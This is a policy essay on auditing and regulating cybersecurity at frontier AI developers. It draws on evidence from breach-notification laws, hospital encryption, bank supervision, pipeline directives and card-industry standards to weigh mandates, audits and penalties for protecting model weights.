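One auditor may not suit every part of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it in nine audit regimes, nearly all of them American. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial products, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

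Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain, and mistakes could badly harm outsiders. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, the government is heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the auditors.

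Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave audits of management and security, and tests that only send questions to a model, mainly to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for its share of the work.

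The study describes who carries out audits, but it doesn't measure which arrangement works best. It assumes that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's risks. Some of its measures are also rough, such as the number of Google News results, which it uses to judge how much the public cares about an industry's risks. The pattern is a useful guide to what governments have found practical, but they may have chosen badly.

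The recommendation on security also seems too simple. Private firms routinely audit passwords, access lists and backup systems. But a developer's defences against a foreign state meet all of the study's conditions for public involvement. The details are extremely sensitive, checking them is expensive, the risk is uncertain, and a theft could harm millions of people. Government inspectors examine cybersecurity themselves at American nuclear plants.

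It would make sense to divide security audits between private firms and government according to the strength of the attacker that the defences are meant to stop. The US Defense Department does something like this with its contractors. Accredited private firms assess many of the companies that handle sensitive information, while the department's own staff assess those that need the highest level of protection. For frontier AI, private firms could check security measures up to about the third of RAND's security levels, and government teams could test defences against attacks by states.

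### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Companies look for a lenient auditor | Companies can't pick the best specialist, and a new auditor has to learn their systems |
| Pooled fees | Auditors fear losing income, or charge too little to do the work | A levy on developers, and somebody to manage it |
| Accreditation | Auditors lack the necessary skills | Exams and vetting, and fewer auditors at first |
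| Rotation | Auditors become too close to a client | Lost knowledge, and more outsiders who have seen the defences |
| Audit standards board | Auditors use different standards, and nobody checks their work | Inspectors' salaries, and years of work on standards |
| Public auditors | Private firms lack classified information, or shouldn't see the most sensitive systems | Perhaps hundreds of specialist staff |

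Legislators are likely to choose accreditation and rotation first because they sound strict and cost little. Gujarat had both, and its auditors still falsified their reports. Accreditation shows that an auditor can do the work, but it doesn't make honest work profitable. Rotation brings in a new auditor, who wants the company's business just as much as the last one did.

Rotation would work better with assigned auditors. A state could assign each developer an auditor for a single three-year term, which neither side could end early without the state's agreement. The auditor would have time to learn how the company works, and couldn't win another term by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to understand a client.

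Pooled fees would cost very little by industry standards. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year for an AAL-2 audit, in which the auditor samples logs and tests key systems, the fund would need $10 million a year. Repeating one audit in five would add about $2 million, bringing each developer's share to $1.2 million, or about 0.24% of the Illinois law's revenue threshold. The fund would have to set fees high enough to attract good firms, because auditors can earn more by working for the developers.

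An audit standards board for frontier AI would cost more per company than the PCAOB, which had a budget of about $350 million in 2023 but supervises the auditors of thousands of companies. The board could start with perhaps twenty or thirty people, and it could be useful before it had a complete set of standards. In its first year, it could decide how auditors should sample an access log and what they must see before confirming that no single person can copy the weights, and it could begin inspecting audits against those rules.

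Public auditors also have conflicts of interest. Suppose a team from an intelligence agency tests a developer's defences and finds an unknown flaw in software that foreign governments also use. The agency may want to keep the flaw secret so that it can spy on those governments, which would leave the developer exposed. The US government has a process for deciding when to disclose such flaws, but the agencies that might want to exploit them take part in it. A law that sent government teams into AI companies should require the teams to tell the developer about every weakness they find, or at least to help it block attacks that exploit the weakness without explaining the flaw.

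## Whether regulation has improved cybersecurity

Security rules that sound sensible don't always improve security, as compulsory password changes showed. Governments and industries have regulated cybersecurity in hospitals, banks and shops for about twenty years, and the US government began regulating pipeline cybersecurity in 2021. There is therefore some evidence about which rules have worked, but less than one might expect, mainly because the obvious test, counting breaches before and after a new rule, can give the wrong answer.

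### Why breach counts mislead

*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of breaches become public, so a law can reduce breaches and still increase the number the public hears about. Suppose companies suffer 100 breaches a year and 3 become public. A new disclosure law then leads companies to prevent 20 breaches, and 30% of the remaining 80 become public. The public now hears of 24 breaches, eight times as many as before. Better monitoring can also raise the number of known breaches, because a company that starts keeping logs discovers intrusions it would once have missed.

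*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that disclosure laws have changed which breaches companies announce and how quickly, so breach figures from before and after those laws aren't comparable. Comparing regulated companies with unregulated ones is also hard, because governments tend to regulate the companies that attackers most want to break into. A regulated bank may suffer more breaches than an unregulated bakery even if the rules help.

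A legal duty to report incidents still leaves gaps in the data. The UK's NIS Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks used freedom of information requests to collect figures from each regulator, and found that 30 incidents were reported in 2024, none of them by the energy sector. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that funded their research, recorded 89 serious incidents in a twelve-month period that mostly overlapped with 2024.

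This doesn't prove that companies hid incidents, because the centre also helps organisations outside the regulations. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the reporting duty. A spy who copies files doesn't disrupt a service, so the operator may not have to report the theft. In English healthcare, every cyberattack that met the reporting threshold in 2024 was ransomware, while 36% of the attacks in US government advisories involved espionage. The Illinois law on frontier AI has a similar loophole for stolen model weights.

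### Laws that make companies admit breaches

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and every other American state eventually followed. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) avoids the problem of counting breaches by measuring identity theft instead, using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compares the change in complaints in states that passed a law with the change in states that didn't yet have one, allowing for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

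In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. A still earlier version, using data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%, according to the security expert Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. All three versions suggest a small benefit, but the estimate is rough, since it roughly tripled with two more years of data.

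The study has other weaknesses. Many victims of identity theft never complain, and a new law may lead more of them to do so by raising awareness, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The researchers tried to account for this by counting newspaper mentions of identity theft in each state. They also couldn't tell whether companies had improved their security or victims had just taken more precautions, such as freezing their credit.

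States also passed their laws at different times, which can distort the results of the usual statistical method. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used a newer method designed for this situation. It compares each state with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path before the law. Kesari also estimated the effect of each part of the laws separately.

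| What the law requires | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Telling state regulators about breaches | About 10% lower |
| Reporting the loss of encrypted data too | About 10% lower |
| Telling the people affected, or letting them sue | 3% to 5% lower |
| Reporting even breaches the company considers low-risk | About 5% higher |

People who receive too many warnings may start to ignore them, which could explain the last figure. These differences may also explain why Romanosky and colleagues found no extra benefit from stricter laws. They counted a law as strict if it set a low threshold for notification and let victims sue. If the low threshold does harm and the right to sue helps, the two effects could cancel out.

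Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, were more pessimistic. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no fall in later misuse of the data. The first result is hard to interpret because increased reporting could hide a real fall in breaches. The second is more worrying for supporters of the laws. Together, the studies suggest that making companies notify the public has had a small effect at best, and that making them notify a regulator may be more useful.

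In *Cybersecurity* (2025), France's data protection regulator, CNIL, estimates that EU data protection law has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft. CNIL applied reductions of 2.5% to 6.1%, taken from earlier economic studies, to the cost of identity theft. It didn't measure any change in European identity theft. CNIL also enforces the law whose benefits it was estimating.

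Disclosure laws are supposed to work partly by making customers leave careless companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this at Home Depot, an American chain that lost data on 56 million payment cards in 2014. They used one bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 stores. Customers at 188 of these could easily have switched to a rival Lowe's store within three miles. After the breach became public, sales at those stores did no worse than sales at the other 114.

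The sales figures are too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 15%, but the number of visits probably didn't fall by more than about 5%. One retailer's experience also can't show how every market behaves. Still, the result weakens the case that embarrassment will make companies spend more on security.

### Encryption in hospitals

Encryption is probably the most popular measure to put in a technology mandate, but one study links it to more data breaches. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9% of them had a publicised breach. After controlling for size, pay and other software, they found that hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one.

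A hospital that expects a breach may be more likely to buy encryption, which would make encryption look harmful. To get around this problem, Miller and Tucker used laws in some states that excused companies from reporting the loss of encrypted data. These laws gave hospitals a reason to buy encryption that was unrelated to their own risk. Among hospitals that responded to this incentive, encryption raised the chance of a publicised breach by about 1.5 percentage points, which would nearly double the average risk.

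The increase came mainly from lost equipment and fraud by insiders. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff take less care of a laptop when they think nobody else can read it, and that managers become careless about who has access. They admit that this is speculation. In one Michigan case, a thief took a laptop that held data on 28,400 patients, and the encryption was useless because a nurse had kept the username and password with it.

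The study counted only breaches that became public and didn't measure the harm they caused. Losing a laptop that nobody can read may do no harm. The survey asked hospitals whether they used encryption, but not how much of their data it covered. Only eight of the breaches involved hacking, too few to show much about outside attackers. The study is weak evidence that encryption causes breaches, but it better supports the conclusion that buying encryption isn't enough. It also fits Kesari's finding that states do better when they make companies report the loss of encrypted data, since exempting such losses rewards companies for installing encryption even if nobody looks after the keys.

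### Supervisors and bank spending

More recent evidence comes from European banks. In March 2023 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would test how well the 109 largest banking groups in the euro area could recover from a cyberattack. Every bank answered a questionnaire with 395 items. The ECB examined 28 of the banks more closely, sending in inspectors and requiring the banks to restore critical systems from backups. It didn't publish any bank's results, and it promised that the test wouldn't directly affect how much capital a bank had to hold.

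*Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) used confidential data to study how the banks responded. It classed banks as "laggards" if they had spent less on cybersecurity in 2020 and 2021 than their characteristics predicted. After the announcement, laggards increased their spending by 34% relative to other banks. The increase was concentrated among the laggards that the ECB examined closely, which raised their spending by a further 57%.

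There are several reasons for caution. The paper is a preliminary draft, and three of its six authors work for the ECB. Banks that spent unusually little in 2020 and 2021 might have increased their spending anyway, although tests on other periods showed no similar effect. A new EU law on banks' digital resilience came into force in January 2023 and gave them two years to comply, which probably put the most pressure on the banks that were furthest behind. The ECB chose the 28 banks partly for their importance, not at random. Above all, the study measured spending, and nobody yet knows whether the money prevented any breaches.

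### The pipeline rules after Colonial

In May 2021 criminals used ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, to attack Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The attack hit Colonial's business computers, but the company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and many filling stations ran out of petrol.

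The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until May 2021 it relied mainly on voluntary guidelines. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that these lacked key measures. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), TSA issued a directive on 27 May 2021 ordering operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, keep a security coordinator available at all times, and compare their defences with the guidelines. On 19 July a second directive added requirements for specific protective measures, a plan for responding to attacks, and a yearly outside review of each operator's network design.

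TSA used emergency powers, so it didn't have to hold the usual public consultation. Operators objected that many of the requirements were unworkable for their systems, according to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2022). Columbia University researcher Jason Healey recounts in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* (2026) that one rule gave them just 15 days to patch critical flaws. An office can usually restart its computers overnight to install a patch, but a computer that controls pumps may have to run for months without stopping, and a faulty patch could interrupt the flow of fuel.

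TSA changed some of the patching deadlines in December 2021. In July 2022 it replaced the list with four results that operators had to achieve, according to TSA (2022):

- The pipeline can keep operating safely if someone breaks into the office network, and the other way round.
- Only authorised people can get into critical systems.
- The operator monitors those systems for attacks.
- The operator patches software in a timely way, starting with the greatest risks.

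Each operator has to write a plan for achieving these results, get TSA's approval and follow the plan. TSA called the new rules performance-based, but most of them are closer to what Coglianese calls management-based, because TSA mainly checks a plan. The first result is the exception, because an inspector could disconnect the office network and see whether the pipeline kept running. That result also deals directly with what happened at Colonial.

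In 2022 TSA said it would begin work on a permanent regulation with full public consultation. In 2023 it added a duty to test and evaluate the plans (TSA, 2023). A filing shows that it was still collecting the plans under the emergency directives in January 2026, more than four years after the attack (TSA, 2026).

Nobody has shown whether pipelines are now safer. In 2023, the department's inspector general found that TSA had no formal system for tracking whether operators had carried out the directives, HSToday reports. A year later, GAO said the directives didn't match leading practices against ransomware, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*. TSA also hadn't acted on four of the six recommendations GAO made in 2018.

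A few years without a serious attack wouldn't show whether the rules work either. If an attack as serious as Colonial's happens once every ten years on average, there is about a 60% chance of seeing none in five years even if the rules do nothing. The case shows that a regulator can write a prescriptive rule in weeks and replace it within about a year. But TSA replaced its rule in response to complaints about practicality, not evidence about security, so the change isn't evidence that the new rule works better.

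### Certified companies that lost card data

The payment card industry has combined prescribed measures with outside assessment since 2004. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a standard, PCI DSS, which applies through contracts to businesses that handle card data. Its twelve main requirements include changing the default passwords on equipment, encrypting card data sent over public networks, keeping logs, and testing defences. A business may not keep a card's security code after the bank has approved the payment.

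The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, usually by an accredited firm that they choose and pay. Smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. The card companies can impose fines through the merchants' banks, so the system is fairly strict even though most of it isn't law.

Several companies have passed an assessment and suffered a large breach soon afterwards, or at the same time. The supermarket chain Hannaford received its certificate in February 2008, while malicious software was copying card numbers in its stores. The payment processor Heartland had also passed its latest assessment in 2008, the year intruders stole data on as many as 130 million cards. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, two months before intruders began taking data on 40 million cards from its tills.

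Defenders of the standard reply that none of these companies was really compliant. In 2009 a senior Visa executive said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach, and Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant firms. This reply has some merit, because an assessment describes a company on the days when the assessor visited, and somebody may open a gap in the firewall a week later. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that only about 28% of those it checked between yearly assessments in 2019 were fully compliant.

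But the same figure makes the claim weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches. If most companies are violating some part of the standard on any given day, most breached companies will be too. An investigator who arrives after a breach also looks much harder than a yearly assessor and already knows that something went wrong. If such an investigator would find at least one failure at 95% of all companies, breached or not, the chance of finding a failure at every one of twenty breached companies would be about 36%, even if compliance did nothing to prevent breaches.

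A fair test would send investigators as determined as those who examine breached companies to a random sample of companies that hadn't suffered a breach. The standard would look useful if far fewer of these companies failed, but if nearly all of them did, the finding that breached companies weren't compliant would mean very little. Deciding after a breach that the company wasn't compliant also protects the standard and the assessors from blame, so the people who wrote the rules shouldn't make that judgement.

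Some parts of the standard have probably helped. A thief who breaks into a shop's database will find less to steal if the shop hasn't kept the security codes. But a ban on keeping data after a sale made no difference at Home Depot, where thieves put software on the tills that copied card details as customers paid, when the shop still needed them. AI developers have the same problem, because a model's weights have to be available whenever the model is running.

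### What compliance costs, and ways to reduce it

Healey thinks cybersecurity regulation has brought substantial improvements, but that it too often produces "checklist compliance", which creates more paperwork than security. The blank template for a security plan under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, is over 50 pages long. Rules for the electricity grid require companies to record everyone who enters a server room and to keep the log for 90 days.

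The second example seems badly chosen. Healey says such a rule raises costs without improving security, but a list of who entered the room is one of the first things an investigator would want after a theft. For a room that holds a frontier model's weights, 90 days may even be too short.

Healey also reports that representatives of the financial industry told the White House in 2023 that the heads of security at their firms spent between 30% and 50% or more of their time on compliance. These firms wanted fewer and simpler rules, so they had a reason to give a high figure. It is also unclear what they counted as compliance. An executive who reviews which employees can reach customers' data is complying with a rule, but would probably do the same work without one. The figure covers only senior staff and does not show whether the rules prevented any attacks.

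Healey's more useful argument is about how specific a rule should be. Performance-based rules, such as requiring recovery from an outage within two hours, are difficult because security is hard to measure. Prescriptive rules, such as requiring patches within 15 days, are too rigid for some companies. But a general principle leaves companies to guess what the regulator wants. The Pentagon once told its contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner", wording it has since withdrawn. Under that rule, an official who thought a week was reasonable could punish a contractor for taking a month.

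Healey hopes that new technology will make this choice easier. OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security rules and plans, lets a company's systems report their own settings. Software can then turn the same information into separate reports for several regulators, which could save dozens of hours on a single plan. FedRAMP has begun using OSCAL. This would make compliance cheaper without improving the rules themselves.

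Continuous testing goes further by using automated tools to look for weaknesses all the time. Most companies pay for a test attack only once or twice a year, so a weakness that appears the day after a test may stay open for months. Healey names two companies that sell continuous testing and discloses a seat on the advisory board of one of them, Praetorian. The idea has merit regardless of who profits from it, because frequent tests shorten the time a company is exposed. If a company makes a harmful mistake on a random day and the next test catches it, the company is exposed for an average of six months with yearly tests and half a day with daily ones.

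Healey's most ambitious example is chaos engineering, which Netflix has practised for about fifteen years. The company switches off random parts of its own system, from single servers to whole regions, so that its engineers have to build a service that keeps running. If a regulator asked whether such a company could cope with an outage, the company could show that it had coped with ten that day, which is much better evidence than a written plan.

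But it is evidence about outages, and a thief who copies model weights doesn't cause one. An AI developer would need a different exercise, such as creating a worthless file that looks like a set of weights, protecting it in the same way as the real ones, and having people and software try to copy it out every day. A regulator could then ask how many attempts succeeded and how quickly the security team noticed the failed ones. The results would still depend on how skilled the attackers were.

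To encourage these methods, Healey suggests letting companies that use them skip some of the usual checklist. The precedent is Basel II, an international agreement on banking rules, which let sophisticated banks use their own models to measure operational risk, including cyber risk. But in 2017 the Basel Committee decided to scrap that option, because the models were complex and banks' methods varied so much that nobody could compare the results. A regulator that lets AI developers replace a checklist with their own tests would need to set the terms of those tests itself.

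### How much of this applies to AI developers

People have disagreed about how far lessons from cybersecurity apply to AI. When NTIA, a US technology policy agency, asked for views on making AI companies accountable, some respondents thought existing cybersecurity practices could already cover AI, some wanted to adapt them, and others thought they were a poor model. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) favored adapting them and advised against relying entirely on voluntary measures. How far the lessons apply to the security of model weights depends on the specific finding.

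The estimates for breach notification don't transfer to AI security. Some of the fall in identity theft may come from people freezing their credit or cancelling a card after learning of a data theft, but nobody can cancel a stolen model. Kesari's finding that notifying regulators helps may still apply, and it supports requiring AI developers to report incidents to a regulator.

The payment card industry also gets feedback that AI developers lack. When criminals use stolen cards, banks notice the fraud and can trace the cards back to a particular shop. Home Depot apparently learned of its breach only when a journalist reported it, but a developer whose model weights are stolen may get no such clue.

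Even with perfect information about thefts, regulators couldn't quickly tell whether a rule had worked, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose there are five, and a new rule cuts each one's yearly chance of having its weights stolen from 10% to 5%. The expected number of thefts would fall from one every two years to one every four. Regulators would need more than thirty years of data to be reasonably sure that the rule had worked, and by then both the attackers and the models would be very different. They will therefore have to judge AI security rules mostly by test attacks and near misses.

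Most of the evidence also concerns criminals or careless employees. *Banking system stability* (2025), for example, reports fewer and less costly cyber incidents after countries passed laws against cybercrime. Such laws punish attackers rather than tell companies how to protect themselves, and an intelligence officer working from another country has little reason to fear them. The findings about careless employees are more relevant, because a state can also use an old account that a developer has left open without multifactor login. Encryption would also do little to stop a dishonest engineer, since it did little to stop dishonest hospital staff.

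The pipeline operators' main complaint is less relevant to AI developers, who run modern computers and change their software constantly. A 15-day deadline for patching would be much easier for them than for a company with decades-old pumps. The failure to follow up on the directives is a more serious warning, because a new AI office with few staff could easily repeat it.

Of the companies studied, the European banks were most like frontier developers, because they were few and large, and one careless bank could endanger the others. Close examination seems to have made the laggards spend more on security, without any need to publish their weaknesses. It is much less certain whether extra spending would stop a state from stealing model weights, since RAND's experts couldn't agree on what would.

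## When regulation is likely to improve AI security

RAND's experts largely agreed on basic measures such as multifactor authentication, but they disagreed about how to stop a state from stealing model weights. A regulator therefore has good grounds to require the basic measures but poor grounds to prescribe particular defenses against states, even at the same company.

### Matching the rule to the problem

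Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of rule mainly on whether the government can measure the result it wants at a reasonable cost and whether the companies are alike. Companies are alike in this sense if they work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly.

| | Companies are alike and change slowly | Companies differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Technology mandate or performance-based rule | Performance-based rule |
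| **Results are hard to measure** | Technology mandate | Management-based rule |

These are tendencies, and they accept that good management may sometimes do more than any available technology even where companies are alike.

Since a regulator can't reliably count thefts of model weights, AI security mostly belongs in the bottom row. The column is harder to choose, because frontier developers train similar models on similar chips but change their methods within months. Their login systems also change much more slowly than the tools they give to AI agents, so it makes more sense to choose a column for each security measure than for the whole industry.

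*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also judges each requirement separately, placing it on a spectrum from broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules. It argues that a requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. Specific rules also become more attractive when companies need legal certainty or when their interests differ from the public's. Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details depends partly on who has the expertise, who can update the details quickly, and whose interests match the rule's aim.

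Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices. They thought rules on reporting information about models could be quite specific, because governments already know roughly what to ask for. They wanted rules on testing for dangerous capabilities to stay abstract, because the science was still young. They placed security controls in the middle. These depend heavily on how a company implements them, and in 2024 nobody was sure which AI-specific attacks were feasible. But national security experts have long experience of state attackers, and specialists had already written fairly prescriptive guidelines.

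Their overall advice is to begin with principles, supervise companies closely, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. This assumes, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That assumption is plausible, but judging practices also takes skill. When American meat plants had to write safety plans, the government already had inspectors in every plant. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's auditors, which found that these inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

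A new AI office could have the same problem. Without experts, it would do better with specific rules, because a junior inspector can check for multifactor login but can't judge a plan for resisting foreign spies. Schuett and colleagues partly accept this. They want governments to build expertise urgently, and say a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, beginning with detailed rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But Schuett and colleagues point out that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI companies know more than regulators about almost everything except the methods of foreign intelligence services.

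### When a mandate does more than an audit

A rough calculation with invented numbers can show when a mandate is worth more than an audit. Suppose a weakness at one developer costs the public an expected $100 million a year, and either policy would cost $10 million a year. A mandate removes the weakness if the assumptions behind it hold, which has probability *h*. An audit removes it if the auditor finds it, with probability *d*, and the company then fixes it, with probability *f*. In millions of dollars a year, the mandate's net gain is 100*h* − 10 and the audit's is 100*df* − 10, so the mandate is worth more when *h* is greater than *df*.

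| Invented case | Assumptions hold | Auditor finds it | Company fixes it | Mandate's net gain | Audit's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar measure | 90% | 60% | 80% | $80 million | $38 million |
| Untested measure | 30% | 60% | 80% | $20 million | $38 million |
| Untested measure, weak follow-up | 30% | 60% | 30% | $20 million | $8 million |

If the mandate and the audit cost the same, the mandate is better when *h*, the chance that its assumptions hold, is greater than *df*. In the first two cases *df* is 48%, so the audit is better if *h* is below 48%. If the mandate cost $20 million more than the audit, that threshold would rise to 68%. In the last case the auditor is just as skilled, but companies ignore most of the findings, so even a mandate that will probably fail is worth more than the audit.

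A government could use both policies. If their chances of success are independent, using both gains about $44 million for the untested measure with good follow-up, which is more than either policy gains alone. For the familiar measure, adding the audit costs $10 million and prevents only another $5 million of losses. Most proposals to combine policies don't include an estimate of whether the second one is worth its cost.

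The calculation covers one developer, but mandates and audits also differ in how their failures are spread across developers. Suppose there are five developers with similar models, and both policies have a 48% chance of protecting each one. If the mandate protects either all five or none, there is a 48% chance that all five are safe. If the audits succeed or fail independently, that chance is only about 2.5%. The mandate is therefore much better against a thief who needs only one model. The audits are better if the greatest danger is an attack on all five developers at once, because the mandate has a 52% chance of leaving every developer exposed, compared with about 4% for the audits.

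### Whether the penalties are large enough

Any of these rules will change a company's behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Illinois's fines may be too small for that. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Suppose a developer's published framework promises a security control that costs $40 million a year, and the developer secretly leaves it out. If the attorney general has a 50% chance of discovering and proving this, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $500,000. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make cheating unprofitable. The attorney general might count several violations, such as breaking the framework and making a false statement about it, but would need to prove 28 of them, all fined at the maximum rates, to exceed that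 amount. By comparison, the daily penalties in the proposed FRONTIER Act could reach $80 million in 80 days.

Lost business could matter much more than the fine. If customers who learned about the missing control would withdraw contracts worth $200 million in profit, a 50% chance of their finding out would cost the developer $100 million on average. If the company can redact the finding and that chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is only $20 million and cheating becomes profitable again. Cheating stops being profitable when the chance reaches roughly 20%. Illinois's redaction rules may therefore affect companies' behaviour more than the size of its fines. Home Depot's shoppers hardly reacted to its data breach, but a bank or government department buying AI services can insist on seeing evidence before it signs.

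Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer describe a company considering a study of its own operations. The study has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, so the company would pay up to $100,000 for it. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement that would cost the company $2 million and benefit only the public, and that the government would force the company to make it. On average, the company would now lose $100,000 plus the cost of the study, so it doesn't do the study.

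An AI developer that must repair every weakness it finds has a reason to avoid test attacks. A law should therefore require developers to look for weaknesses as well as repair them, and could reduce the penalty for those they report themselves. Requiring only a plan probably wouldn't be enough, because protecting model weights usually doesn't save money. Using fewer toxic chemicals often does, which may help explain the results of one survey of firms covered by the Massachusetts law on those chemicals. About 80% said they had carried out at least some of their planned reductions, although the law didn't require them to. Coglianese and Lazer think food companies should have to both plan and act, because contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant. Stolen weights may be even harder to trace.

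### Keeping up with attackers

Public catalogues listed about 29,000 new software flaws in 2023 and about 48,000 in 2025. AI models can now find such flaws themselves, as OpenAI's agents did, but finding flaws faster doesn't give companies more engineers to repair them. A team that learns of 30 flaws a week and can repair 20 will have a backlog of 520 after a year.

If a rule gave the team 15 days to fix every flaw, the team would break the law however hard it worked. The rule might also push the team to fix the easiest flaws first. A better rule would set short deadlines only for flaws that attackers are known to use or that lead directly to the weights. Since 2021, the US government has similarly given its civilian agencies deadlines to fix flaws on an official list of those already exploited.

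Yearly audits are slow too. The attack on Hugging Face came only six or seven weeks after OpenAI's first warning sign. An auditor who visited on one random day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of arriving between the two. Models also change between audits, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex early in 2026 and GPT-5.6 that summer.

The Illinois General Assembly covered part of this gap. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A report every three months would have had about a 50% chance of falling between the May warning and the July attack. But the company writes the report, and OpenAI's staff hadn't understood what the warning meant. It would be more useful to require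 an outside review whenever an agent makes a forbidden connection or a company gives a new model wider permissions.

### The EU's goal and list of measures

The EU's Code of Practice combines a goal with a list of measures. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its security rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The code asks for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Companies could dispute what is adequate, so the code also makes each developer set a Security Goal. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that this goal must name the attackers the defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

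The code then lists protective measures. A developer may replace many of them with others that achieve the same objective, for instance because its computers work differently. The list gives an auditor something definite to check without requiring a particular technology. But the code mentions state attackers only indirectly, as part of "other expected threat actors", so a developer has some room to decide how seriously to take them. The developer is also the first to judge whether its substitute measures are good enough.

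The research centre CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. But the Act itself requires developers to protect the most capable models, so a company that doesn't sign the code has to show in another way that it complies. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, far more than the $40 million saving in the earlier example. It is too early to know how often the Commission will use this power.

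### Standards written outside government

A law can also refer to technical standards that engineers write and update outside government. In the EU, regulators presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the law. This works well if the standards are ready when companies have to start complying. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that the EU's standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and border control. The Commission then proposed postponing parts of the AI Act to 2027 and 2028.

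Until the delayed standards arrive, companies have to decide for themselves what the law requires, and courts may later judge them by the documents they wrote. Those standards don't cover the theft of frontier models, but Illinois could have a similar problem. Its law requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and this requirement will do little for defences that no standard covers yet.

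Old standards can also cause trouble. American employers still use federal guidelines from 1978, written for paper tests, to decide whether AI hiring tools are fair. Just Security sensibly proposes testing any rule by asking whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A law could pass that test from the start by including a short official list of measures that applies until a suitable standard is ready. Companies on the standards committee would then gain less from delaying the standard.

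### Letting companies choose between openness and liability

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a newspaper column from March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer proposes a way to regulate AI companies even though regulators can't see their true costs or daily behaviour. A company could either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Ideally, safe companies would choose the audit because they have little to hide, and risky ones would choose liability because an audit would ruin them. The regulator could then tell from each company's choice whether it is risky.

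This works only if the penalties are set at the right level. Let *a* be the cost of openness, *q* the chance that the auditor exposes a risky company, and *F* the resulting penalty. A safe company chooses openness if *a* is less than the damages it would expect to pay under strict liability. A risky company stays out of the audit if its own expected damages are less than *a* + *qF*.

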